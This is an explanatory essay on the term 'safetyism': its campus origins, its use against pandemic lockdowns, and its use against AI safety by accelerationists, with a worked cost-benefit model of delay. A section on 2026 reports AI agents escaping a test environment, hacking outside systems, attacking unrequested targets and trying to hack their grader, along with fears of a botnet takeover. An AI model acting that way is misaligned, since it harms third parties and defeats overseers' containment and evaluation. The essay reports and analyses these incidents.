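# "Safetyism" and "safetyist": how a word for campus overprotection came to be used against AI safety

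## What "safetyism" meant on campus and in the pandemic

Safetyism is a hostile name for a culture that treats safety as a sacred value, one its holders refuse to weigh against anything else. The word entered print in 2018 as a description of American universities, and opponents of pandemic lockdowns began using it in 2020. Since 2023, when an essay titled "Against Safetyism" appeared, critics have applied it to people who work on AI safety, meaning research and policy intended to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Many of those people worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. The critics are often accelerationists, who want faster AI development with few restrictions. Some accelerationists identify with e/acc, or "effective accelerationism", an online movement whose name plays on effective altruism, a movement that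 seeks the most effective ways of doing good and funds a good deal of AI safety work.

### Where the word came from

Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt popularized the word "safetyism" in *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018). Lukianoff, a lawyer, was then president of the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), a group that defended free speech on campus, and Haidt is a social psychologist at New York University. In the book's acknowledgements, they credit Pamela Paresky, then Lukianoff's chief research officer at FIRE, with "coining the term". In the 2015 Atlantic essay that they later expanded into the book, they had instead used "vindictive protectiveness", which Commonweal explained as safeguarding students by punishing anyone who broke the norms of expression.

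Dictionaries offer no earlier use, though there may well be stray ones from before 2018, since anyone can add "-ism" to a noun. Wiktionary's *safetyism* derives the word from "safety" plus "-ism" and defines it as "an obsession with keeping people safe from perceived threats". A newer version of the entry, reproduced in legost.in's *safetyism*, adds only that the 2018 book popularised the word. The dictionary definition is much looser than the book's, because it leaves out trade-offs and would fit almost anyone who worries a lot.

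The complaint is decades older than the word. The humorist P. J. O'Rourke was using "safety Nazi" by about 1980, according to the Cato Institute, and in 1982 wrote a magazine article against seatbelts and safety bumpers. In Cato Unbound's *Smothered by Safety* (2013), Lenore Skenazy, who campaigns for giving children more freedom, borrowed the author Gever Tulley's term "dangerism" for imagining the worst possible outcome of ordinary things until they seem dangerous. Her example was a set of federal playground guidelines that proposed removing tree stumps as tripping hazards. Lukianoff and Haidt thank Skenazy among the experts who helped them. But O'Rourke and Skenazy were mocking the fear of physical injury, and "safetyism" was meant to cover fear of emotional harm as well.

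### The definition and its parts

In *The Safety Police*, an article for The Saturday Evening Post, Haidt and Lukianoff define safetyism as "a culture or belief system in which safety has become a sacred value", so that people will not make the trade-offs that other practical and moral concerns demand. Safety takes priority "no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger". They call safety good and object only to carrying it to an extreme. By this definition, a parent who keeps a child off a busy road after considering the child's loss of independence is cautious, but one who refuses to consider it is a safetyist.

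Haidt and Lukianoff also argue that this culture reinforces itself. In their account, adults shield children from every imaginable danger and teach them to stay "emotionally safe". The children get less practice at coping and grow more fragile, which leads adults to protect them even more. Haidt and Lukianoff compare this to the effort to keep children away from peanuts, which they say became a main cause of the allergies it was supposed to prevent.

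The emotional part of safetyism depends on what psychologists call concept creep, the gradual widening of a harm-related concept to milder or different cases. For example, a school programme against severe bullying may expand until adults step into ordinary one-off quarrels. "Safety" widened in the same way. People once took it to mean physical protection and now take it to include emotional security, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How safety first ethos is destabilizing US society* (2019). In a passage quoted in The Islands Grapevine's *Shucking Oysters* (2024), Lukianoff and Haidt argue that once the concept has crept far enough, a speaker's intent stops mattering, "only perceived impact does", and almost any remark can count as harmful or even violent. They also argue, in a line quoted by the Theopolis Institute, that equating "emotional discomfort with physical danger"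 does practical damage because it leads people to protect one another from the experiences that would make them stronger.

Under all this lie three beliefs that the book, in a passage reprinted by iMonk (2018), calls the Great Untruths:

- Fragility: hardship does lasting damage, or in the book's phrase, "What doesn't kill you makes you weaker."
- Emotional reasoning: a person's feelings are a reliable guide to what is really going on.
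- Us versus them: everyone is either good or evil, and the two sides are at war.

To count as a Great Untruth, an idea must contradict both ancient wisdom and modern psychological research on well-being, and it must harm the people who embrace it. The three untruths fit together fairly well. If students are fragile, an upsetting lecture can injure them. If feelings are reliable, being upset proves the injury. And if the world divides into good and evil people, the lecturer must be evil.

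The definition gives two tests for later uses of the word. One is whether the accused refuses all trade-offs, and the other is whether the feared harm is mere discomfort. Refusing trade-offs is the core of the definition, and it is a demanding standard, since most people who want more safety will give up some of it for something else. Discomfort is not strictly required, because Lukianoff and Haidt also apply the word to parents who fear kidnappers, but it is much of what makes the campus case persuasive. Their remedy is exposure, on the theory that hardship toughens people, but the saying they defend is about what doesn't kill you, so the remedy doesn't help with a danger that might.

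### How well the campus diagnosis holds up

The book relied heavily on anecdotes. In a 2022 paper in *Personality and Individual Differences*, Jared Celniker and three colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, reported what they described as the first empirical test of one of its claims, that safetyist beliefs go together with distorted thinking. Sanchez (2022) reports in *Cognitive distortions linked to safetyism beliefs, support for trigger warnings* that 786 people from the university's participant pool, most of them women, filled in an online survey for course credit. They rated how often they fell into ten common cognitive distortions, such as treating a small setback as a disaster. They also rated their agreement with "safetyism-inspired beliefs", their belief that words can harm, and their support for trigger warnings, which are notices that course material may distress some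 readers. P2P Foundation's *Trigger Warnings* gives one belief on the scale, that "only the emotional impact of those words on the listener matters".

Students who reported more cognitive distortions also agreed more with the safetyist beliefs. The link remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for resilience, analytic thinking and other psychological and demographic variables. Distortions also predicted the belief that words can harm and, according to the abstract reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Safetyism and Cognitive Distortions*, support for the broad use of trigger warnings. Students who avoided conflict or held more liberal views agreed more with the safetyist beliefs, while more resilient or more analytic students agreed less.

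This supports a small part of what Lukianoff and Haidt said. In a sample of 786 people, a simple correlation of about 0.07 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even though it would account for only half a percent of the variation between people. The survey took one measurement at one university, so it cannot show whether distorted thinking produces safetyist beliefs, the beliefs produce the distortions, or something else produces both. Celniker and colleagues acknowledged this and added that distortions might go with extreme beliefs of any kind. They had also built the safetyism scale for this study and wanted a better one. The beliefs that Sanchez lists from it concern intent, emotional pain and speech as violence; a student could hold all of them and still be willing to trade safety for something else. The Washington Examiner nevertheless presented the correlation as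 causal in its headline, *Cognitive dysfunction makes college 'snowflakes' melt*.

Lukianoff and Haidt date the change on campuses to about 2013. John K. Wilson, who shares their dislike of safetyism, denied in *The Myth of the Campus Coddle Crisis* (2018) that any such change had happened. Lukianoff and Haidt's main evidence for a new majority view among students was a 2017 survey in which 58% thought it important to belong to a campus community "where I am not exposed to intolerant and offensive ideas". Wilson pointed out that 91% in the same survey thought it important to be exposed to other students' ideas, even ideas different from their own. At least 49% must therefore have agreed with both statements, which is hard to reconcile with a value that allows no trade-offs.

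Wilson sees safetyism as an excuse that administrators sometimes give for censorship, and thinks they would find another if it vanished. That is probably too dismissive. The political scientist Scott Lemieux, who is critical of the campus chapters, acknowledged in the American Association of University Professors' *The Campus PC Panic* that the book has systematic data showing more calls from the left to disinvite speakers since 2000. He objected that such calls are few compared with the number of speeches, and that the claim that students routinely seek out safe spaces rests on one incident at Brown University. Safe spaces are also not especially new. *Making safe spaces safer* (2025) traces one of their origins to feminist consciousness-raising groups between 1968 and 1988.

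Moira Weigel, reviewing the book for The Guardian in September 2018, disputed the idea that the harm was imaginary. Weigel argued that Lukianoff and Haidt could tell students their troubles were all in their heads because they themselves lived free of discrimination, while many of those students really were more likely to be poor, in debt, or the victims of rape or police violence. Conor Friedersdorf replied in The Atlantic that Weigel had focused on their motives instead of their claims. Hudson, in *A Shallow, Leftist Critique of "The Coddling of the American Mind"*, added that Weigel had misreported their view of intersectionality, the theory of how different kinds of disadvantage combine, since they call the insights behind it valid and useful. Both replies seem fair, but Weigel's main point still holds. Anyone who calls a fear safetyism has usually already decided that the danger is small,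 and on campus people disagreed about how large the danger was.

Other critics think the students were never fragile. John Warner argued this in the Inside Higher Ed column "Safetyism Was Never Real", and Times Higher Education's *Today's students are anything but coddled* similarly argues that people hiding from scary ideas would not be out on campus demonstrating. American Compass' *On the true nature, and danger, of safetyism* makes a version of the argument from the right, about a dispute among law students at Yale. In its account, the complainants look like ambitious people damaging potential rivals, having learned that claiming to be unsafe is the quickest way to get an institution on their side. If so, the students were using safety as a tool, and at most the administrators held it sacred.

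Hardly anyone applies the word to themselves. A writer in the Star Tribune who thought the left had a point about civility still put "safetyism" in quotation marks and attributed it to other people. The nearest thing to an exception is *Combat Safetyism*, by Lamusse, Rākete and Hansen (2025), queer and trans activists in New Zealand who organised against attacks by Destiny Church, a far-right group. They criticise their own side for putting the immediate safety of protesters ahead of the struggle, but they too use the word for a fault. The campus sense also remains current. In *Safetyism has made society terrified of disagreement*, Gujon (2026) accuses universities of teaching students to avoid intellectual conflict at all costs.

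### Lockdown

In spring 2020, people began applying the word to the pandemic, not just to speech. Matthew Crawford, a writer on work and risk, used it in an UnHerd essay that opens with the example of a hillside trail in California. The city had closed the trail to mountain bikers because "group rides increase your risk of exposure", but still allowed groups of hikers. Crawford suspected that hikers who had long wanted the bikers gone were using the virus as a pretext, and that the language of safety made the pretext hard to challenge.

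Crawford's essay also offers a broader theory of how safety rules accumulate. As people become safer, he argued, they grow less able to tolerate the risk that remains. Public bodies have to compete for funds by making the strongest case they can that their work is urgent, and they seldom give up emergency powers. Crawford called this combination a ratchet. He thought people put up little resistance because safetyism had displaced the other moral feelings that might have led them to resist, especially among professionals used to deferring to experts. By contrast, nobody wore a mask in the welding-supply and auto-parts shops he visited.

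This is a plausible description of institutional incentives but an odd example of safetyism, because the second half of the essay accuses the same authorities of caring too little about safety. Crawford suggests that the World Health Organization opposed early travel restrictions to avoid offending China, and that Californian health officials worried more about stigma than about deaths. Officials who behaved like that were putting other concerns ahead of safety, which is the opposite of treating it as sacred. Crawford himself also calls a pandemic "a deadly serious business", so the feared harm was more than discomfort. A critic could make his remaining charge, that the rules were inconsistent and burdened the wrong people, without using the word "safetyism".

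Paresky, who had coined "safetyism," was more careful. In the 2020 New York Times essay *Safetyism Isn't the Problem*, Paresky noted that people worried about the side effects of lockdown had begun applying the word to social-distancing measures they thought extreme. Paresky pointed out that everyone tolerates some risk, though people differ in how much. People who hear only the most alarmed officials will think the whole lockdown side is obsessed with avoiding the virus at any cost, while those who hear only from people who call the virus a hoax will think the other side is equally obsessed with freedom. Yet many on the left accepted some risk and wanted a slower reopening, and many on the right objected to mandates but would wear a mask indoors. Paresky warned that both sides would come to resemble each other's extremes by reacting to them.

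Paresky did think that some lockdown supporters had adopted the safetyist mentality, which showed in their difficulty changing course even when doing so might save lives. Evidence was growing that the virus rarely spread outdoors, but authorities were closing beaches and requiring masks in the open air instead of sending people outside. This is a better test than Crawford's because it can be applied to a deadly threat. Someone for whom safety is sacred may keep a precaution that a cautious person would drop on learning that it does no good.

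Later writers have mostly not kept to that standard. A contributor to Prospect's *Can bureaucracies ever protect you?* (2021) applied the word to two social workers who found the writer's parents, aged 88 and 90, frail and in bed on a Friday with no carer due that weekend. The parents wanted above all to stay in the house where they had lived for 48 years. The writer agreed that the danger was real, since an emergency could have happened at any time. The dispute was over who should decide whether to take that risk. By July 2026 Peter Smagorinsky, a retired University of Georgia professor, had seen critics apply the word to padded playground equipment, school crossing guards and vaccine requirements. He was unsure whether they would also apply it to the secure doors that schools install against gunmen.

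## "Against Safetyism" and the argument that caution is the greater danger

Some opponents of lockdown thought that precautions against a real danger were doing more harm than they prevented. In 2023 Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber made a similar complaint about AI safety, where the feared harm was far larger and had not yet happened. Hobart writes a newsletter on finance and technology, and Huber is a writer and tech founder. The online magazine Pirate Wires published their essay "Against Safetyism" on 17 April. Less than four weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, had released an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

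Hobart and Huber (2023) think that predictions of doom rest on bad assumptions. In their opening paragraphs, which RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* reprints, they pick out two thought experiments. "Roko's basilisk" is a future AI that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. The "paperclip maximizer" is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. They say such stories depend on the assumptions that nobody can contain AI or build safety measures into it, that natural selection will act on it, and that a superintelligent AI will "invariably turn evil".

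The last of these is a misreading. The point of the paperclip story is that a machine wouldn't have to be evil to kill everyone, because pursuing a dull goal without regard for anything else would be enough. The assumptions about containment and safety measures are stronger than the argument needs. In 2023 some people did predict near-certain doom, but someone who sees a one in twenty chance that the safeguards fail also has good reason to worry, and Hobart and Huber's objection doesn't apply to them.

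Mike Solana, the editor of Pirate Wires, was more guarded in his preface. He said he was "not a blind accelerationist", called AI fundamentally unpredictable and thought concern about it was generally justified. He objected to the quality of the criticism, such as complaints about chatbots breaking up marriages, and to remedies such as "firebombing data centers". In March, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Solana thought the AI safety people were "a little bit out of control", and that safetyism was "perhaps" more dangerous than the field's most existential concerns.

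Hobart and Huber had largely dropped the "perhaps" by the time they published *Boom* (2024). In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, they write that "AI safetyism" has become so dominant in Silicon Valley that the obsession with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could slow progress enough to become "an existential risk in itself". They group it with what they consider similar mistakes, including the campaigns against nuclear power and fracking and the view that space exploration is escapism.

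Taken literally, this is a very large claim, because a decade of slower progress would cause neither extinction nor a permanent loss. Hobart and Huber's claim holds only if the slowdown becomes permanent or leaves humanity without a technology it needed to survive something else. Nuclear power is a good precedent for them because caution about reactors lasted for decades, and utilities meanwhile burned a great deal of coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

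But in a discussion published by Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, one participant called the choice between safetyism and anti-safetyism a false dichotomy and said that much of the work on nuclear safety was very good. Containment units and other safety engineering helped prevent casualties. So the nuclear industry had both useful safety work and, if the critics are right, ruinous overcaution, and the word "safetyism" doesn't help anyone tell them apart in advance. Engineers could also study a reactor accident and improve the next design, which nobody could do if AI caused human extinction.

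### The argument in steps

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and has invested heavily in AI, gave the fullest early statement of the case. He set out every step of the argument across two long essays in 2023: "Why AI Will Save the World", which a16z published in June, and a manifesto in October.

1. Delay forgoes benefits. In the October essay, Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He calls preventing such an AI from existing "a form of murder".
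2. Regulation entrenches the companies already on top. Andreessen borrows an idea from economists, who noticed that two groups supported the American prohibition of alcohol: Baptists, who thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally and did well out of the ban. He thinks that sincere people who fear AI are playing the Baptists, and that large companies will write the rules.
3. Rivals do not wait. Andreessen considers the greatest risk of all to be that China achieves global dominance in AI and uses it for authoritarian control.
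4. Caution therefore raises the total risk. The technology arrives anyway, in fewer or worse hands, and the public has weaker defences against criminals who use it, since Andreessen expects the best defences to be AI systems too.

It is hard to deny that if AI is going to cure diseases, delaying it would do some harm. The evidence that regulation entrenches the leading companies is weaker. Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. The banks that were "too big to fail" became much larger after it passed, but they might have grown without it. These claims are also in some tension, because rules that suit the leading companies are unlikely to slow them down much, so the benefits of AI would not be delayed much either.

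An invented example shows what the conclusion depends on. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year costs a share *d* of the value of humanity's future, and cuts the chance of losing all of that future by *r*. The delay pays when *r* exceeds *d*. (This is an approximation. If *p* is the chance of losing everything without the delay, the exact threshold is *d*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *d*), because waiting costs nothing in a future that was going to be lost anyway. With *p* at 10% and *d* at 0.5%, it comes to about 0.45%.)

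Suppose *d* is 0.5%. If the year of delay cuts the risk by one percentage point, the world gains about 0.5% of its future. If it cuts the risk by 0.1 points, the world loses about 0.4%. If the delay hands the lead to a careless rival, *r* may be negative. At −0.2%, the world loses 0.5% from the delay and 0.2% from the added danger, for a total of 0.7%. Andreessen's steps about incumbents and rivals are reasons to think that *r* is small or negative, and his step about benefits is a reason to think that *d* is large.

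Most of the disagreement probably comes from different estimates of *p*, since a delay cannot remove more risk than there is. Reason reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next decade at 10%. If so, a year's delay would need to remove only about a twentieth of the risk to be worth 0.5%. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, even a delay that made AI perfectly safe would not be worth 0.5%.

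People also differ about *d*, and 0.5% may be too high, which would favor the accelerationists. About 60 million people die each year, less than 1% of everyone alive, and no one expects next year's AI to save all of them. For someone who gives equal weight to future generations, a year is a tiny part of the whole, so *d* is almost zero. Such a person will accept nearly any delay in return for a small cut in risk, which looks to others much like refusing all trade-offs. I suspect this is the main reason the charge of safetyism seems plausible.

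It is still a calculation, and it would come out against the delay if *r* turned out to be negative. A safetyist in the 2018 sense would support the delay whatever the numbers, because someone who holds safety sacred doesn't consider *d* at all. Likewise, anyone who rejects every delay, however much risk it would remove, is treating speed as sacred, and calling delay murder comes fairly close to that.

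### What Andreessen attacked, and under what name

Andreessen makes much the same complaint as Hobart and Huber, but he does not use the word "safetyism" in either the manifesto or the June essay. In the essay he criticises "doomers", "AI alignment" and "trust and safety", the work that online platforms do on abuse and harmful content. The manifesto names two anonymous accounts associated with e/acc, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, as "patron saints". This shows sympathy with the movement, but it is not evidence that the movement's founders used the word.

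The manifesto mostly calls overcaution the "precautionary principle", which is roughly the idea that people should hold back from an activity that might do serious harm, even without proof that it will. Andreessen believes that the principle would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire, and that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power. That origin is doubtful, since scholars usually trace the principle to West German environmental law in the 1970s. The objection to the principle itself is stronger, because a rule that considers only the harm an activity might do ignores the harm of going without it. Lukianoff and Haidt described the same fault.

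Andreessen then weakened the argument by listing his enemies. He included "existential risk" alongside "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety" as names for a single campaign of demoralization. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) fairly points out that if he had stopped before the list, he would have had a powerful argument that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation.

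The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, replying to the June essay, objected that Andreessen conflates worries about misalignment with the policing of content. Andreessen does discuss killer AI and "harmful" output under separate headings, but he tells readers that "AI alignment" is the term used by people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and he predicts that it will lead to ever-growing demands for censorship, as social media moderation did. AI researchers mostly use the term for the problem of whether a system will do what its developers want at all. A developer with no interest in policing speech would still have that problem. Andreessen's slippery slope argument raises a reasonable worry about chatbots that refuse to discuss things, but it has no bearing on whether an AI agent might break into someone's computers.

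The disagreement may also be about values. AI Frontiers' *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* describes it in terms from the writer Virginia Postrel, another of Andreessen's patron saints, who contrasted "dynamism", a world of constant creation and competition, with "stasis", a regulated world that values stability and control. A dynamist may dislike licensing and monitoring even where they would reduce the risk. One can count the lost freedom as part of *d*, but people who agree about every forecast could still disagree about how much that freedom matters.

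### The charge in 2026

In 2023 Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis was, and how anyone would know when AI was entering a danger zone. He also maintained that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. By the autumn of 2026 these claims could be tested against real incidents. That summer an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and in another incident an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both incidents from Euronews, and adds that the European Union's AI Office asked the two companies for more documents because those they had volunteered were insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's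 AI Act covers such cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by 6 December formal investigations looked close, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the OpenAI incident in more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

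These incidents undercut the list of assumptions in "Against Safetyism". Two of the most safety-conscious companies in the industry tried to contain their agents and failed. The agents did something nobody wanted without having turned evil or evolved. The incidents fall far short of extinction and do not settle how large *p* is, but the possibility that containment might fail is no longer hypothetical.

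Amodei's response is a useful test of the charge because he wants to slow down and explains what he would give up. He agrees with the accelerationists about 2023, when he thinks a pause "made little sense" because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers would have had little to study, and he compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Someone who held safety sacred would have wanted that pause anyway. He believes that current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms of the example, he thinks *r* was close to zero in 2023 and has since risen.

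In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies, and would limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI. Under that limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not get ahead. He also accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero.

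Anthropic's own sacrifice is small, and it is hard to see it as a refusal to make trade-offs. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. At the invented rate of 0.5% of the future lost per year of delay, about 0.06% would be lost if the entire field waited six weeks, and only Anthropic did.

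Many people in AI safety think Amodei has traded away far too much. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After Anthropic promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the new speed from 50 km/h to 85. The comparison assumes a good deal, since a driver loses almost nothing by stopping. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. But if China is determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing. Even this much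 stricter position depends on what rivals do, so it doesn't meet the 2018 definition of safetyism either.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, told CBS News in September that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The two accusations fit together poorly, because Amodei would be one of Andreessen's Baptists if he were panicking, but a bootlegger, who doesn't hold safety sacred, if he wanted rules in order to shut out competitors.

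The evidence on motive is mixed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and wants companies that obey the rules to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. A company seeking a cartel would normally ask for the opposite. But large companies can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than newcomers can, so the rules could entrench Anthropic whatever Amodei intends.

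Matthew Petti made the broadest version of the case in "The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe", published on 22 September 2026 in Reason, a libertarian magazine. Petti argues that would-be regulators, some of them industry leaders, are pushing to keep AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He cites AI 2027, a pair of scenarios by several prominent people in AI safety, in which even the happy ending has the American government forcing all the labs to consolidate under presidential control. He argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public knowing less about the state of AI and without the technology to defend itself against harmful uses. He also thinks the movement's beliefs about superintelligence lead companies to make strange design choices that make AI harder to control.

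This is an argument that *r* is negative, and it should be answered as one. It is strongest against plans to centralise AI development, which carry a real danger of concentrating power that safety advocates have sometimes taken too lightly. It is weaker against Amodei's proposals, which would put outside evaluators inside the companies and so should leave the public better informed. Petti also complains that the movement fails to deliver safety, and someone who cares a great deal about safety could make the same complaint.

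## "Safetyist" as a name for people, and how they respond

Petti and Andreessen were arguing against a movement, whereas "safetyist" is a name for a person. Critics of AI safety used it in November 2023, during a boardroom dispute at OpenAI. On Friday the 17th, the nonprofit board that controls the company dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and gave little explanation beyond a vague complaint about his communication. By Monday, about 700 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter telling the board to resign and threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. The board had meanwhile hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, who had said publicly that he wanted AI to slow down. Altman was back in charge within days.

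### Swanson's list

Bret Swanson, a technology analyst, published the post *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* in Infonomena that Monday, while the outcome was still undecided. He wrote that the weekend had made Silicon Valley aware of a "bizarre class of people" who are obsessed with policy and prone to panic and fantasy. He called them "safetyists", "decels" (short for "decelerationists"), "doomers" and "effective altruists". He conceded that the groups "do not overlap 100%" and that some board members belonged to none of them, but he thought they shared relationships and a philosophy.

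Swanson uses the pandemic to explain what he thinks is wrong with these people. He groups climate, pandemics and AI as disasters that philanthropists first tried to prevent and then built an industry around. In his telling, foundations spent a decade or more and tens of billions of dollars on pandemics, research meant to prevent an outbreak let the virus loose, and lockdowns, school closures and mandates then did further damage. He calls all this safetyism, and describes climate policy as the "OG", or original, global version. He puts AI next, citing limits on computing, a "coup" at OpenAI and, as a last resort, air strikes on data centres.

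This analogy is weak. Scientists still dispute where the virus came from, but if Swanson is right, researchers caused the pandemic by making something dangerous to learn how to protect people from it, which would be a failure of caution. The stricter AI safety advocates make a similar criticism of Anthropic, which builds frontier models partly to study how to make them safe. A commenter on the post also objected to the analogy, saying that "a sore lack" of safetyism had let the pandemic spread.

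Swanson's best-known effective altruist, Sam Bankman-Fried, fits even less well, because he did not hold safety sacred. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and a jury had convicted him of fraud about two weeks earlier. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of losing it, and Bankman-Fried was willing to take it more than once. After ten rounds, the chance that anything was left would be about 0.1%.

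It is also unclear whether the board acted out of fear of AI. Swanson was guessing when he suggested that the directors thought Altman was moving too fast. Another comment under his post quotes The Wall Street Journal, which reported that Altman thought people "overly concerned with safety and influenced by effective altruism" had taken over the board. In a footnote to a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, tells readers who still believe in a "safetyist plot" that they haven't been keeping up, and says the board acted because Altman was "not consistently candid". Toner has an interest in saying so, but the board gave roughly the same reason at the time. Both explanations could be true, since directors who think a technology might kill people have more reason to mind if the chief executive misleads them about it.

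### Four labels for different things

"Doomer" refers to a belief about how likely a catastrophe is, and "decel" to a policy preference for slower AI development. An effective altruist belongs to a movement, or at least shares its ideas. "Safetyist" refers to an alleged attitude to risk, the refusal to trade safety for anything else. The same person often fits several of these labels, but can fit one without the others.

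Elon Musk, for example, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 30%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), but went on building AI at his own company. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the field's shorthand for the probability that someone gives to catastrophe, puts the estimates of Musk, Altman and Amodei at about 10 to 25% and describes their companies as staying "firmly on the path of unabated AI development". All three endorsed some kind of pacing in September 2026, but for years they shared the doomers' belief that AI could be catastrophic and did not support the decels' policy of slowing it down.

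The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is closer to the reverse. She belongs to the "AI ethics" camp, whose members favour regulation but tend to think that people overstate the speed of AI progress, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reproduces an MIT Technology Review article. Many of them have dismissed superhuman AI as science fiction or a scam. An accelerationist might well call them decels, but they aren't doomers. They are often critical of effective altruism too. In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping Silicon Valley philosophies, including effective altruism.

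By 2026 people on opposite sides of the debate over AI were using "effective altruist" as an insult. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that on 16 September an account linked to the Department of War, the renamed American defence department, posted that "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The post came amid a political backlash against people who wanted AI restrained. Two months later Williams (2026) complained in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement was entangled with the AI companies and too willing to let AI take over from humanity. Williams, who could reasonably be called a decel, plainly doesn't want to be called an effective altruist.

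People use "doomer" in at least three senses, although it looks more precise because it seems to refer to a probability. In the narrowest sense, a doomer thinks catastrophe is very likely, perhaps above 80%. In a looser sense, a doomer expects AI to turn out mostly bad. In the broadest, a doomer is anyone who thinks the risk is high enough to worry about. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar, came close to the broadest sense in a January 2024 piece in Prospect. He described the OpenAI affair as an apparent clash between accelerationists and doomers, and defined doomers as thinkers "who believe AI could lead to the destruction of humanity".

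The choice of sense makes a great difference. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from eleven well-known people. The narrowest sense fits three of them: Roman Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks. The broadest fits ten, if a 10% risk is enough to worry about, and leaves out only Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who puts the risk below 0.01%. (The eleven did not all mean the same thing by "doom". For some it is extinction, and for others a permanent loss of human control.)

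*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long been sceptical of such scenarios, treats this as an astonishing belief. Yet the higher figure comes from an article in which Alexander explains why he is *not* as much of a doomer as some people. Pinker's subtitle distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, which lets a critic attack a forecast without accusing anyone of an irrational attitude to risk.

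Most AI researchers may be doomers in the broadest sense of the word. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a comparably "permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. Grace had run earlier editions of the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

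These researchers may not be good at forecasting how their work will affect the world, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. But even if the true share is well under half, "doomer" in this sense no longer describes a fringe group.

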